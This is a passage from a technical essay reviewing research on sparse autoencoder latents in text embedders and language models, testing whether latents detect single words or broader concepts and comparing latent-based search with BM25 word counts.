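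Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how specific the latents were. They took each latent's strongest examples, computed the share p<sub>t</sub> of its total activation that fell on each token *t*, and measured the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent active only on *bridge* has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. A match with one word is therefore good evidence that the vectors preserve the word, but poor evidence that training contributed much to the match.

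### What follows one word and what doesn't

Shin and Kim, in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, give examples from E5-large-v2, a text encoder that people use for search. They split Wikipedia articles into about 3.8 million sentences, trained a top-k autoencoder on the pooled embeddings, and had GPT-4o-mini name latents from the sentences that activated them most. The last column of the table is a guess, based on those example sentences, at which named dimension would best match each latent.

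| Latent | Label | In the example sentences | Likely best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | Reference to Number 21 | A uniform number, 21 fatalities | The word *21* |
| 1427 | "Ajax" | A football club, a ship, a Greek hero | The word *Ajax* |
| 11 | Rosetta & Rose Entities | *Rosetta*, *Rosemont* | A word starting with *rose* |
| 8408 | Phrase: "There is" | "There has to be", "is there?" | The word *there*, in some uses |
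| 487 | Quotations and Citations | "According to Mahatma Gandhi:" | A colon at the end |
| 311 | Disaster Impact | "hardest hit", "Damage was heaviest" | No single word |

Latent 230 is the simplest kind of match, since its examples have little in common except the number. *Ajax* is more interesting because the word count matches the latent across all three meanings. With Wikipedia articles or sense-tagged words as dimensions, the latent would split into several partial matches, and if we had tried only those, we might have concluded that it was incoherent.

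Neither example for latent 11 contains the word *Rose*, so a search over whole words could easily miss what they share. Counting strings of letters would find it, provided the strings mark where a word begins, since otherwise *prose* would count too. Matching latent 487 requires a reference that keeps punctuation, which many text-processing programs delete before any counting.

The label for latent 8408 doesn't fit its examples very well. Only one of the three begins with *There is*. The others are "There has to be something better" and "What else is there?" Counting the word pair *there is* would miss both. Counting *there* would find all three, but it would also find *we went there*, so we should expect high recall and lower precision. O'Neill and colleagues mention labels made from short word sequences as a cheaper alternative to labels from a language model, and this latent is a reason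 to try sequences of several lengths.

For latent 311, no word occurs in all three examples, though *hardest*, *hit* and *heaviest* each occur in two. The sentences clearly belong together, but a search for one matching word would return something like *hardest* with a mediocre score. A latent can therefore be meaningful even if its best score is low.

A test that doesn't need a name can separate the two cases. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* gives a language model four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asks for the odd one out. The odd text activates other latents, so it doesn't stand out merely for being unusual. The test also samples texts at different activation strengths, whereas Shin and Kim base their labels only on the strongest. If the model can pick out the odd text but the latent matches no word, the problem is probably the list of names.

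GPT-4o-mini labeled each latent using only the sentences that activated it most strongly, so we don't have precision or recall for the labels. We know that some sentences with *21* activate latent 230 strongly, but not how many other sentences with *21* leave it inactive. Finding out would require a large collection of sentences, because the median latent was active in only about one sentence in 100,000, or roughly 38 of the 3.8 million. In a sample of 10,000, half of the latents would probably never be active.

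Shin and Kim also argue that their latents represent distinct concepts because the latents' directions are nearly perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between two directions was 0.041. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so random latents would look even more distinct by this measure.

They did test whether some labels describe what a latent contributes to search. For the query "The bridge construction was delayed due to an update in safety requirements", they set latent 6188, labelled "Bridge Infrastructure", to zero, rebuilt the embedding, and searched again. Two of the original top five results mentioned a bridge. None of the new ones did, and most were about delays or regulations in other kinds of construction. This is encouraging, but the first search used the original embedding, so some of the change could come from rebuilding it. Useful comparisons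 would be a search using the rebuilt embedding with nothing removed, and another with a random active latent removed instead.

### How many latents are lexical

Clavié and colleagues attempted a count for search encoders, using the token-level autoencoders whose latents they had scored with BM25. They sorted one autoencoder's 32,768 latents into three types.

| Type | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
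| Lexical | About a third | *bridge*; *normal* |
| Narrow semantic | About 10% | *buy*, *bought* and *purchase*; football roles |
| Broad topical | The rest | Ancient history and archaeology; software development |

Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro assigned the types. Clavié and colleagues then checked a random sample of 500 and agreed with all of them. If the sample is representative, they would disagree with fewer than about 0.6% of the rest. But they were reviewing existing answers, and people tend to agree with an answer they are shown more often than they would reach it themselves. They also checked only the model's judgement, not whether each lexical latent is active on most occurrences of its word.

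That gap matters even for latent 4384, the *bridge* latent. Its three published examples, *Covered Bridge*, *Moore's Creek Bridge* and *Mount Hope Bridge*, all look like names, so the latent could be active on *bridge* everywhere or mainly in the names of bridges. An easy check would be to count how often it is active in phrases like *a bridge over the river*.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used numerical criteria instead. They examined 3.9 million latents from six language models, none of them text embedders, and looked for latents dominated by one word and its variants. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens with the highest activations and required three things:

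- The highest activation is well above the second, with a gap of at least 0.3, where the gap is (v₁ − v₂)/v₁. Activations of 10 and 6 give 0.4.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens are the same word or variants of it.
- The token is a complete word and not a piece of one.

In GPT-2 Small, only 364 latents met all three requirements. Of these, 331 were in the first layer, where they made up 1.3% of the latents. Across all 12 layers, the 364 made up about 0.1%. Dropping the requirement for complete words raised the count to 4,227, so any audit of token latents should include word pieces as well as complete words among its names. Cho and colleagues calculated that 1% of random activation profiles have a gap above 0.77, so the required gap of 0.3 must be fairly easy to reach by chance.

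This is far from a third. Some of the difference may come from the models, since preserving exact words is useful in a search encoder. Much of it probably comes from the definitions, because the share of lexical latents depends on the rule used to count them. For Gemini, a latent can count as lexical even if its second-highest activation is close to its highest.

For some models, Cho and colleagues used another rule. It takes the cosine between a latent's decoder vector and every token's embedding, and computes the gap between the two highest cosines in the same way as before. A latent qualifies if its gap is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2. In most of the autoencoders they compared at one layer, 0.92% to 0.99% of latents qualified. The cut-off limits the share to about 1%, so the similarity of these figures is weak evidence that the result is stable.

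They also checked the latents' existing labels, which language models had written. Of the 364 latents with a dominant word, 64% had a label that contained it. Someone reading only the labels would therefore not learn the dominant word for about a third of these latents. A search over word counts would probably find it.

### Removing a single-token latent

In their main experiment, Cho and colleagues tested whether these latents affect what the model does. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution (its activation times its decoder vector) from the model's internal vector and ran the remaining layers. They measured the change in the logit (the score the model converts into a probability) of the latent's token. As controls, they removed other latents of similar strength.

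In 178 of 208 layers, removing a single-token latent lowered its token's logit more than removing the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. In early layers, the removal mostly disturbed the layers that followed, and in late layers it changed the output more directly.

The effect is reliable but often tiny. In Gemma-2-2B with one set of autoencoders, the median change was −0.0024, which lowers a token's probability relative to other tokens by about 0.2% if their scores stay the same. In Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.37, or about 31%. These figures also partly reflect how the latents were chosen, since removing a latent whose direction resembles the embedding of *bridge* may lower the score for *bridge* just because of that resemblance. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the single-token latents with the most similar directions among the other latents. The single-token latents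 still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine comparisons. But at one early layer of Llama, the average change was −1.91 for the single-token latents and −1.32 for the controls, so much of the effect there may come from direction alone.

The choice of autoencoder also matters. At the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for *al*, as in *et al.*, changed the logit by −0.38 with one autoencoder and −2.72 with another, though both latents would match the same named dimension. Finding a latent for *bridge* therefore shows something about how this autoencoder divides up the vectors, but measuring the word's importance to the model requires a separate test. A text encoder has no next-word logit, so the closest equivalent is to remove the latent and compare the search results, as in the experiment with latent 6188.

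### Naming a latent with many words

Most of the latents that Clavié and colleagues classified were topical, and single words describe these badly. Suppose a latent for storm damage is active in 200 of 10,000 passages. *Damage* occurs in 300 passages, including 90 of the 200, which gives an F1 of 0.36. *Storm* occurs in 250, including 80 of the 200, and also gets 0.36. Neither word is a good name, and their scores differ only in the third decimal place, which is too little to justify choosing one over the other. A list of probabilities for many words includes both.

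Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give a theoretical reason to describe latents like this. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. In the best-known one, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, each word of a document comes from first picking a topic from the document's mixture and then picking a word from that topic. Girrbach and Akata adapt this to embeddings, with directions in place of words:

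1. Each passage has a mixture of topics, and each topic has a direction in the embedding space.
2. The embedding is the sum of many contributions. Each one picks a topic from the mixture and adds a vector in that topic's direction, with a random strength.
3. As the contributions become smaller and more numerous, the embedding approaches *Wa* plus random noise. The columns of *W* are the topic directions, and a<sub>k</sub> is the total strength of topic *k*, which can't be negative.
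4. The most probable strengths for an observed embedding *x* are those that minimise
$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-Wa\|^2+\beta\sum_k a_k$$
where σ² is the variance of the noise and β reflects how unlikely large total strengths are beforehand.

The first term is the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder, and the second is the penalty that the earlier versions placed on total activation. Under these assumptions, a latent is a topic and its activation is the amount of that topic in the passage. A similar argument applies to autoencoders with a fixed number of active latents.

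The derivation has two weaknesses. First, its steps need different values of κ, the constant that sets how closely the strengths in a passage follow its topic mixture. Step 3 treats the strengths and the mixture as the same, which is accurate when κ is large, but the simple penalty in step 4 requires κ = 1. Second, the derivation shows that an autoencoder would be the right tool for embeddings built in this way, but doesn't show that real embeddings are built like this. It is best taken as a reason to try word distributions and then judge them by how well they work.

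To find the distributions, Girrbach and Akata leave the trained autoencoder unchanged and fit a table B, in which B<sub>k,w</sub> is the probability of word *w* under latent *k*. The predicted probability of a word in a passage is

$$P(w)=0.3\,P_0(w)+0.7\sum_k\theta_k B_{k,w}$$

where P₀ is the word's overall frequency and θ<sub>k</sub> is latent *k*'s share of the passage's total activation. Fitting adjusts B to make the words that actually occur as probable as possible, with more weight on words that few documents contain. The P₀ term accounts for generally common words, so the latents don't have to.

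In an invented example, the storm-damage latent has 60% of a passage's activation and a local-government latent has 40%. *Damage* has a probability of 0.05 under the first, 0.002 under the second and 0.001 overall. Its predicted probability in this passage is 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.002) = 0.022, about 22 times its overall frequency. If the word appears, the storm-damage latent gets nearly all the credit. Pairwise matching doesn't divide credit this way, so a local-government latent that is often active in the same passages would also get a respectable score for *damage*.

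To compare the result with ordinary topic models, Girrbach and Akata merged latents with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. They used five text collections, including news, reviews and tweets. A language model rated how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together. It was also shown five of those words plus one from another topic and asked to pick out the intruder, which guessing would do 17% of the time. The table gives averages over the five collections, alongside the best of eight other topic models in each case.

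| Topics | Intruder found, autoencoder | Intruder found, best other | Rating out of 100, autoencoder | Rating out of 100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 45% | 77 | 70 |
| 200 | 47% | 38% | 76 | 68 |
| 500 | 40% | 32% | 71 | 60 |

The margins are large and hold at every size, and the topics also differed from each other more than those of all but one of the other models. However, the scores are for merged topics, which combine latents whose words have similar word2vec or GloVe vectors. Merging could make a list look coherent even if the individual latents were less so. The comparison is also with other topic models, so it doesn't show how a random dictionary would have scored after the same merging.

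Word distributions are a poor choice for lexical latents because the vocabulary in these experiments was the 5,000 most frequent words of each collection after removing very common ones such as *there*. Latent 8408 could only have been described by the words that tend to accompany *there is*, and the colon of latent 487 would have been missing from the vocabulary. Latents that track length, tone or style are also hard to describe with word distributions. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings encode such things, but the fitting procedure will still assign these latents a distribution. For a latent active on angry restaurant reviews, the top words might be *waiter*, *order* and *cold*, and a reader could easily mistake it for a latent about food.

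## Telling a word detector from a concept detector

A latent for angry restaurant reviews is easy to misname because angry diners tend to write about the same things. Most ideas have this problem because people usually express them in the same few words. Suppose again that 120 passages in a collection of 10,000 contain *bridge*. Of these, 114 are about structures that cross something and 6 are about dentistry or card games. Another 12 passages describe such a structure without using the word. A perfect detector for the word would be active on 120 passages, and a perfect detector for the idea on 126. Their outputs would differ on only 18 passages, and the idea detector's F1 with *bridge* would be 2 × 114 / (126 + 120) = 0.93. Real latents are much noisier, so we can't tell from a match score whether a latent detects the word or the idea. To find out, we need texts in which the word and the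 idea occur separately.

### Editing the text

Two edits produce such texts. One changes the words and keeps the meaning, and the other keeps the word and changes the meaning. With the original sentence and one that has neither the word nor the idea, this gives four cells:

| | About a structure | About teeth |
|---|---|---|
| With *bridge* | *Engineers repaired the bridge.* | *The dentist repaired the bridge.* |
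| Without *bridge* | *Engineers repaired the viaduct.* | *The dentist repaired the crown.* |

The next table shows invented activations for five latents. All five are equally active on the original sentence, so only the edits distinguish them.

| *bridge*, structure | *viaduct*, structure | *bridge*, teeth | *crown*, teeth | Reading the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | The word |
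| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | The idea |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The word in one of its meanings |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Either the word or the idea |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | Neither, perhaps repairs |

One set of four sentences isn't enough, though. A latent for *engineers* would also produce the pattern 10, 9, 1, 0, because that word is in both sentences about structures and neither sentence about teeth. The surrounding words have to vary from set to set. A latent for a short list of words, such as *bridge*, *viaduct* and *overpass*, would produce the same pattern, so some paraphrases should describe the structure without any of the usual nouns, as in "The road across the gorge is open again."

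Making an edit that should not matter, such as replacing *repaired* with *fixed*, also helps show how much activations change after any edit. With a top-k autoencoder, one should record each latent's score before the top-k rule applies. Otherwise a latent can drop to zero only because the new words activated other latents more strongly.

### Latents for reasoning

The most thorough use of such edits so far is on language models rather than text encoders. Several groups have looked for latents that track reasoning by finding those that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more of certain words, such as *wait*, *but* and *let*. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents found this way detect the reasoning or the wording. They chose their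 candidates as follows:

1. Sample 1,000 texts from a collection of written-out reasoning and 1,000 from general web text, in pieces of 64 tokens. One reasoning collection consisted of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other of questions and answers on many subjects.
2. Take each latent's highest activation in each text.
3. Compute Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation.
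4. Keep the 100 latents with the largest d.

To test each candidate latent, they ranked tokens by the latent's average activation on them in the reasoning texts. They then inserted the top three into ordinary web text, either at the start, spread through the text, or in place of random words. They also inserted pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. These altered texts belong in the cell with the word and without the idea. They classified each latent using the result from whichever method raised its activation most.

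The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer and both reasoning collections, for a total of 1,400 candidates. Added up over all of them, the results were:

| Effect of inserting tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

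The share with at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90% across the 14 experiments. In supplementary experiments, it was as low as 43% for two older models and as high as 96% with a different way of ranking candidates.

The threshold for a small effect is easy to meet. If activations were normally distributed, a random edited text would have a higher activation than a random unedited one 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, and 71% of the time at a d of 0.8. Taking the best of several insertion methods also raises the figures. The 44% with large effects is therefore firmer evidence than the total of 74%. Inserting three unrelated tokens would be a useful further control, since any stray words make a text unusual.

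Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 of the remaining latents in each experiment, 248 in all. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a latent's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and asked for a hypothesis about what it detects. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- **Text without reasoning that fits the hypothesis.** This counted if the latent's activation was more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
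- **Paraphrases of the reasoning texts that keep the reasoning.** These counted if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.

The process stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds. Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. Many were active on openers such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases like "We are given".

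The test behind the result of zero out of 248 is very strict, so the result is less decisive than it looks. In ten rounds, a capable model can probably find a few exceptions for almost any detector, including a good one. Running the same search on latents for uncontroversial concepts would show how many of them survive. The same language model also wrote the paraphrases and made the final classification, so the result depends on its judgement of whether a paraphrase still contains the reasoning.

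### Why sparsity could favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect word detectors. They model the internal vector for a piece of reasoning as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as *wait*, and *g* is whatever differs between ways of writing out the same kind of reasoning. They treat *g* as random and spread evenly over *m* other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The autoencoder in the model already has a latent for every direction, so any loss must come from sparsity. With a penalty of λ times the total activation, the best code moves every coordinate toward zero by λ/2 and removes any that are smaller than that.

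Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, which keeps 81% of its squared length. If *m* is 100, the other coordinates are typically about 0.1 in size, so about two-thirds of them disappear, and only 15% of their total squared length remains. If *m* is 400, about 1% remains, while the cue still keeps 81%. In general, the share of the varying part that survives is at most

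$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

A top-k rule has a similar effect. With 32 active latents and 1,000 directions, it would keep the whole cue and about 20% of the rest.

However, *g* averages to zero in this model, so the cue is the only direction that all the reasoning texts share. A single latent could therefore detect reasoning only through the cue, no matter how the autoencoder worked. The model assumes that reasoning has no common direction of its own, but whether this is true of real reasoning is an open question. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders train.

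They also note that the experiments tested only single latents, chosen by their difference in activation. Information about reasoning could still be spread over many latents, or a latent could combine a verbal cue with some aspect of the reasoning. They add that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed, as when a model writes *wait* and then corrects a mistake.

This last point also limits the four-cell test. It's easy to reword a mention of a bridge and keep the meaning. But politeness and legal style consist largely of wording, so a paraphrase that removes the wording may remove the concept too. For concepts like these, reporting which edits left the latent active is more accurate than calling it a word detector or a concept detector.

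### Parts of speech and memorised words

Grammar is a useful test case because linguists have already labelled the categories, and the same word can belong to more than one. *Drink*, for example, is a noun in "the drink" and a verb in "to drink". In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used about 252,000 hand-labelled tokens to study how the latents of an autoencoder for the language model Llama-3-8B relate to 17 parts of speech.

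A probe on the latents predicted the part of speech with 88% accuracy. To see how much of this accuracy could come from memorising words, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random part of speech, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Accuracy fell to 54%, and macro F1, which averages the F1 of all categories equally, fell to 0.42. Their text gives the original probe's macro F1 as 0.97, but their table gives 0.78, which fits their reported gap of 34 to 37 points.

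So the latents identify words well enough for a probe to memorise arbitrary labels for more than half of the tokens, but memorising isn't enough to reach 88%. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role. Another of their baselines makes this hard to accept:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original vectors, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
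| Token embeddings, before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The token embeddings contain no context. *Drink* has the same vector as a noun and as a verb, yet a probe on these vectors does exactly as well as the probe on the latents, though the latent probe used about an eighth as many inputs. The random labels are harder to memorise than the real ones, because similar words no longer share a label. With the real labels, a probe trained on *table* and *chair* can predict that *stool* is a noun without information from the sentence. The control therefore rules out pure memorisation of separate words, but it doesn't show that the latents represent grammar beyond what the words themselves suggest.

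The latents that the probe relied on support this reading. For each category, Bondielli and colleagues counted how many of the most useful latents are needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the category's tokens. Nouns need 34 and proper nouns 60, but coordinating conjunctions need only about 4. There are few such conjunctions, and most of their uses are *and*, *or* or *but*, so a latent for each common word would be enough. Bondielli and colleagues also point out that latents for individual forms can cover a category with only a few fixed forms, without any latent for the category itself.

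The groups are also not very specific. On simple test sentences, they covered 94% of the relevant tokens on average, but only 19% of the categories they indicated were correct. Some latents selected for verbs were also active on nouns with the same spelling, such as *drink*. In the four-cell test, this is evidence that those latents detect the word rather than the concept. These results come from one language model and one family of autoencoders. Bondielli and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the latents.

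An auditor can use the token-embedding baseline. If a probe for a category does no better on an encoder's contextual vectors than on its input embeddings, its score is not evidence that the encoder uses context to represent the category.

### Word detectors in untrained networks

Word detectors also help explain why Heap and colleagues got similar explanation scores for trained and random language models, a result that caused some alarm in 2025. Their scoring method makes it less surprising that a network that has learned nothing should have explainable latents.

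The scoring resembles the label test by O'Neill and colleagues, except that the language model judges whether marked tokens in new examples activate the latent. This judgment is very easy if the explanation is "active on the word *bridge*" and the latent is active only on that word. A latent for sarcasm would be much harder to explain and to score, even if it were more interesting.

Random weights don't prevent such latents, and Heap and colleagues show why for a single layer without nonlinear steps. If an input is a sum of a few directions from a long list, it has the form x = Dz + ε, where D holds the directions, *z* is mostly zero and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

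$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an autoencoder can still look for them. In small experiments with random nonlinear networks, the outputs were sometimes easier to describe with a few directions than the inputs were. Heap and colleagues don't settle whether real random transformers mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

The gap in explanation scores between trained and random models was narrower for the larger models, and the reconstruction measures often failed to separate the two as well. The entropy of a latent's activation over tokens did separate them, but high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent encodes a concept, because it was also high in the control with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, where the explanation scores were near chance. A latent is a better candidate for a concept if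 it is active on many different words and someone can also explain it.

Critics mostly accepted the measurements and disputed what they meant. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores are similar because latents for single tokens are the easiest to explain. This commenter checked three latents from random models in the paper's appendix, and all three were for single tokens. Others blamed the scoring procedure and expected the latents from trained models to be much better on inspection.

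The discussion also quotes a 2023 test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents, such as ones for *span* and *nature*, but couldn't make much sense of the rest. This is fairly close to the position of Heap and colleagues, who object to using an average explanation score as evidence that autoencoders find more in trained models, but don't claim that they find nothing more. An auditor can avoid the problem by scoring the single-token latents separately and comparing only the others with those from a random model.

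### Giving every token its own vector

If autoencoders spend many latents on individual words, one solution is to supply the words in advance. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), a paper that first appeared in 2024, adds a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder works as before, but the rebuilt vector for token *t* becomes

$$\hat{x}=W_{dec}z+b+W_{lookup}(t)$$

The last term depends only on which token it is. For *bridge*, the table supplies what the token usually contributes, so the latents need to account only for what is specific to this context, such as whether the passage is about rivers or teeth. Each row of the table starts as the language model's internal vector for that token when preceded only by a start-of-text marker. Training then adjusts the rows, at a higher learning rate than the rest of the autoencoder.

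This reduces the benefit of learning a latent for *bridge*, but the autoencoder could still learn one because its encoder receives the full vector, including the information about the word. A latent from such an autoencoder could therefore be a word detector and should be tested with the same edited texts.

The method also needs a known token at each position, which a pooled embedding doesn't have. The nearest equivalent would be to fit a linear prediction of the pooled embedding from the passage's word counts and train the autoencoder on the residual. The prediction's weights act as a lookup table with a row for each word. If the autoencoder's latents still matched single words, the linear prediction would have missed something about those words. This procedure combines two existing methods, but no one has published a test of it.

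*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes autoencoders that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. It argues that autoencoders trained on token vectors favour surface features because their objective is to reproduce each token's vector. It also applies this criticism to Temporal SAEs, another recent variant. These encourage neighbouring tokens to have similar latents and train a chosen subset of latents to rebuild the token's vector without the others, but they still reproduce one token at a time.

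Larger units may well help, but they don't get rid of word detectors altogether. Shin and Kim found the latents for *21* and *Ajax* using pooled embeddings of whole sentences.

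## Testing whether learned features do more than counts

Even if many of an autoencoder's latents detect words, it may still be useful because its other latents could capture things that word counts miss. We can test this by using the latents and the counts for the same task, such as finding passages that answer a question or picking out complaints from a set of reviews, and comparing the results.

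### A fair comparison

For classification, the comparison has four steps:

1. Compute TF-IDF vectors and latent activations for the same labelled texts, and set some of the texts aside for testing.
2. Train the same kind of classifier on each, with the same range of settings to choose from, and choose using only the training texts.
3. Train a third classifier on the two sets of features together.
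4. Score all three on the test texts.

The third classifier combines counts and latents because two classifiers with similar scores may be right about different texts. In an invented example with 1,000 test reviews, the classifier using counts gets 90% right and the one using latents gets 91%. If the combined classifier reaches 95%, the latents contain useful information that the counts lack. If it stays at 91%, they contain very little such information.

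The latents' one-point lead over the counts is almost no evidence that they are better. Suppose the two classifiers disagree about 60 reviews, with the latents right on 35 and the counts right on 25. If neither were better, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

Testing on texts from another domain also helps. A count classifier trained to find complaints in restaurant reviews may rely on *cold* and *waiter*, which are little use for finding complaints about hotels. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on hotel reviews, while a classifier trained on the latents fell only from 90% to 85%, the latents would have captured more of what complaints have in common.

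Search has no classifier to train, so the scoring rule takes its place. The choice of rule can decide the result, even when every method uses the same one. The table gives the averages that Clavié and colleagues report across five search collections, except the average for plain words, which is calculated from their results for each collection. The measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The latents come from Nomic, a recent single-vector encoder.

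| Vectors | Scored by dot product | Scored by BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 0.381 | 0.582 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.568 | 0.455 |
| Words | – | 0.417 |

The latents do worse than words with BM25 when they are scored by dot product, but they do much better when they are scored by BM25 too. SPLADE does better with the dot product. Clavié and colleagues attribute this difference to how often each item occurs. In ordinary text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. BM25's weighting suits this pattern, which the latents roughly follow. SPLADE's training discourages very common items, so its frequencies follow a different pattern. It's therefore fairer to try several scoring rules for each kind of vector and use separate queries to choose among them.

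BM25's constants should also be free to vary in the word-count baseline, as they are for latents. Clavié and colleagues use a default k₁ of 8 for latents, whereas the earlier example with words used 1.2. In a document of average length, an item with a count of ten contributes five times as much as an item with a count of one when k₁ is 8, and about twice as much when k₁ is 1.2.

### Latents as search terms

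Clavié and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 15 collections of BEIR, a standard test of search across different subjects. They trained the autoencoders on general web text, without any questions or relevance judgements, and averaged the results over five training runs. In BM25, they replaced word counts with the square root of each latent's summed activation. The table gives the average nDCG@10.

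| Encoder | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, without search training | – | 0.245 |

BM25 on plain words scores 0.419. BERT's latents score far lower, although BERT processes the same words. So replacing words with latents can lose information that matters for search, and we can't assume that the latents contain everything in the counts plus something extra.

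Contriever's latents beat words on 14 of the 15 collections. The exception is Touché, a collection of arguments, where words score 0.667 and the latents score 0.357. Word BM25 averages slightly higher than Contriever's usual scoring across all 15 collections, but excluding Touché puts Contriever ahead by 0.434 to 0.401.

The improvement over Contriever's usual scoring could come from restoring word matching that its pooled vectors had lost. The results for individual collections partly support this. The two largest gains are on the medical collection TREC-COVID (from 0.448 to 0.709) and on Touché (from 0.153 to 0.357), which are also the collections where word BM25 beats Contriever by the widest margins. But word matching alone can't explain the third-largest gain, on the fact-checking collection FEVER, where the latents score 0.751, Contriever 0.581 and words 0.481.

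Combining word matching with Contriever might explain the result, though, and I would want to see that baseline. A common way to combine two searches is to give each document 1/(60 + rank) for its place in each list and add the two numbers. A document that comes fifth in both lists gets 2/65 = 0.031, and one that comes first in one list and fortieth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026. If this sum did as well as the latents, the latents would offer little beyond what an encoder and a word index already provide. Clavié and colleagues acknowledge that their latents don't seem to match a true combination of dense and word-based search, but their results tables don't include one.

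For Nomic, the result is a tie. The latents gain only 0.005, scoring higher than Nomic's cosine on eight collections, lower on six and the same on one. Clavié and colleagues also tuned BM25's constants for each collection, whereas cosine has no constants to tune. On the 14 collections for which they report both tuned and untuned scores, the latents average 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 without it, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's cosine.

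Scoring with GTE-ModernColBERT's latents does worse than its usual scoring, which keeps a vector for every token and compares each query token with the document token it matches best. The usual scoring already uses the token vectors directly, so the latents add no new information. The latents help most where an encoder's usual scoring relies on a weak pooled vector.

### Why words win on LIMIT

The clearest example of this is LIMIT, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues on which keyword matching does much better than single vectors. Clavié and colleagues say the difference comes from noisy, word-like attributes that crowd a single vector.

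A rough calculation shows how crowding works. Suppose 10,000 documents each list 50 things that one person likes. Fewer than 20 of the lists include fennel, and the query is "Who likes fennel?" BM25 puts all of those lists in the top 20, because no other document contains the word. Suppose an encoder gives every item a random direction in 768 dimensions and represents each list by the average of its items' directions.

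- A list that includes fennel has a cosine of about 1/√50 = 0.14 with the fennel direction.
- The other items in the list raise or lower that cosine by about 1/√768 = 0.036.
- Lists without fennel average zero with the same spread, so the luckiest 20 of nearly 10,000 still reach about 0.10.

About 85% of the fennel lists would make the top 20. With 200 items in each list, a typical fennel list scores only 0.07, and about 18% would make the top 20. The extra items don't change the count for *fennel*.

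Real pooled vectors can give worse results than this, because vectors for documents in the same format tend to point in similar directions and training may not reward an encoder for recording every item. The table gives the share of LIMIT's relevant documents that each method found.

| Method | In the top 20 | In the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 66.5% | 94.4% |
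| GTE-ModernColBERT | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, latents | 83.2% | 97.8% |
| Contriever | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| Contriever, latents | 51.0% | 92.9% |

Clavié and colleagues claim in their text that latents raise Contriever's score more than 25-fold, but their table shows a gain of about 19-fold for the top 20 and 7-fold for the top 1,000. The gain is large either way, but searching with plain words still finds nearly twice as many relevant documents in the top 20 as searching with Contriever's latents.

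Clavié and colleagues conclude that the limits of single-vector search lie in its scoring. I think they blame the wrong step, or at least don't separate scoring from pooling, because the latents avoid pooling too. Two more tests would separate the steps. One would score Contriever's token vectors directly, the way GTE-ModernColBERT does. The other would train an autoencoder on Contriever's pooled vectors and score those latents with BM25. If the first did well and the second still found only about 3% of the relevant documents, pooling would be the problem, and changing the scoring afterwards would be unlikely to fix it.

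### Latents from pooled vectors

Park and colleagues did search with latents from pooled vectors, though on a different collection. They used SimLM as the encoder and scored its latents with a version of BM25. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten results for web search questions from MS MARCO.

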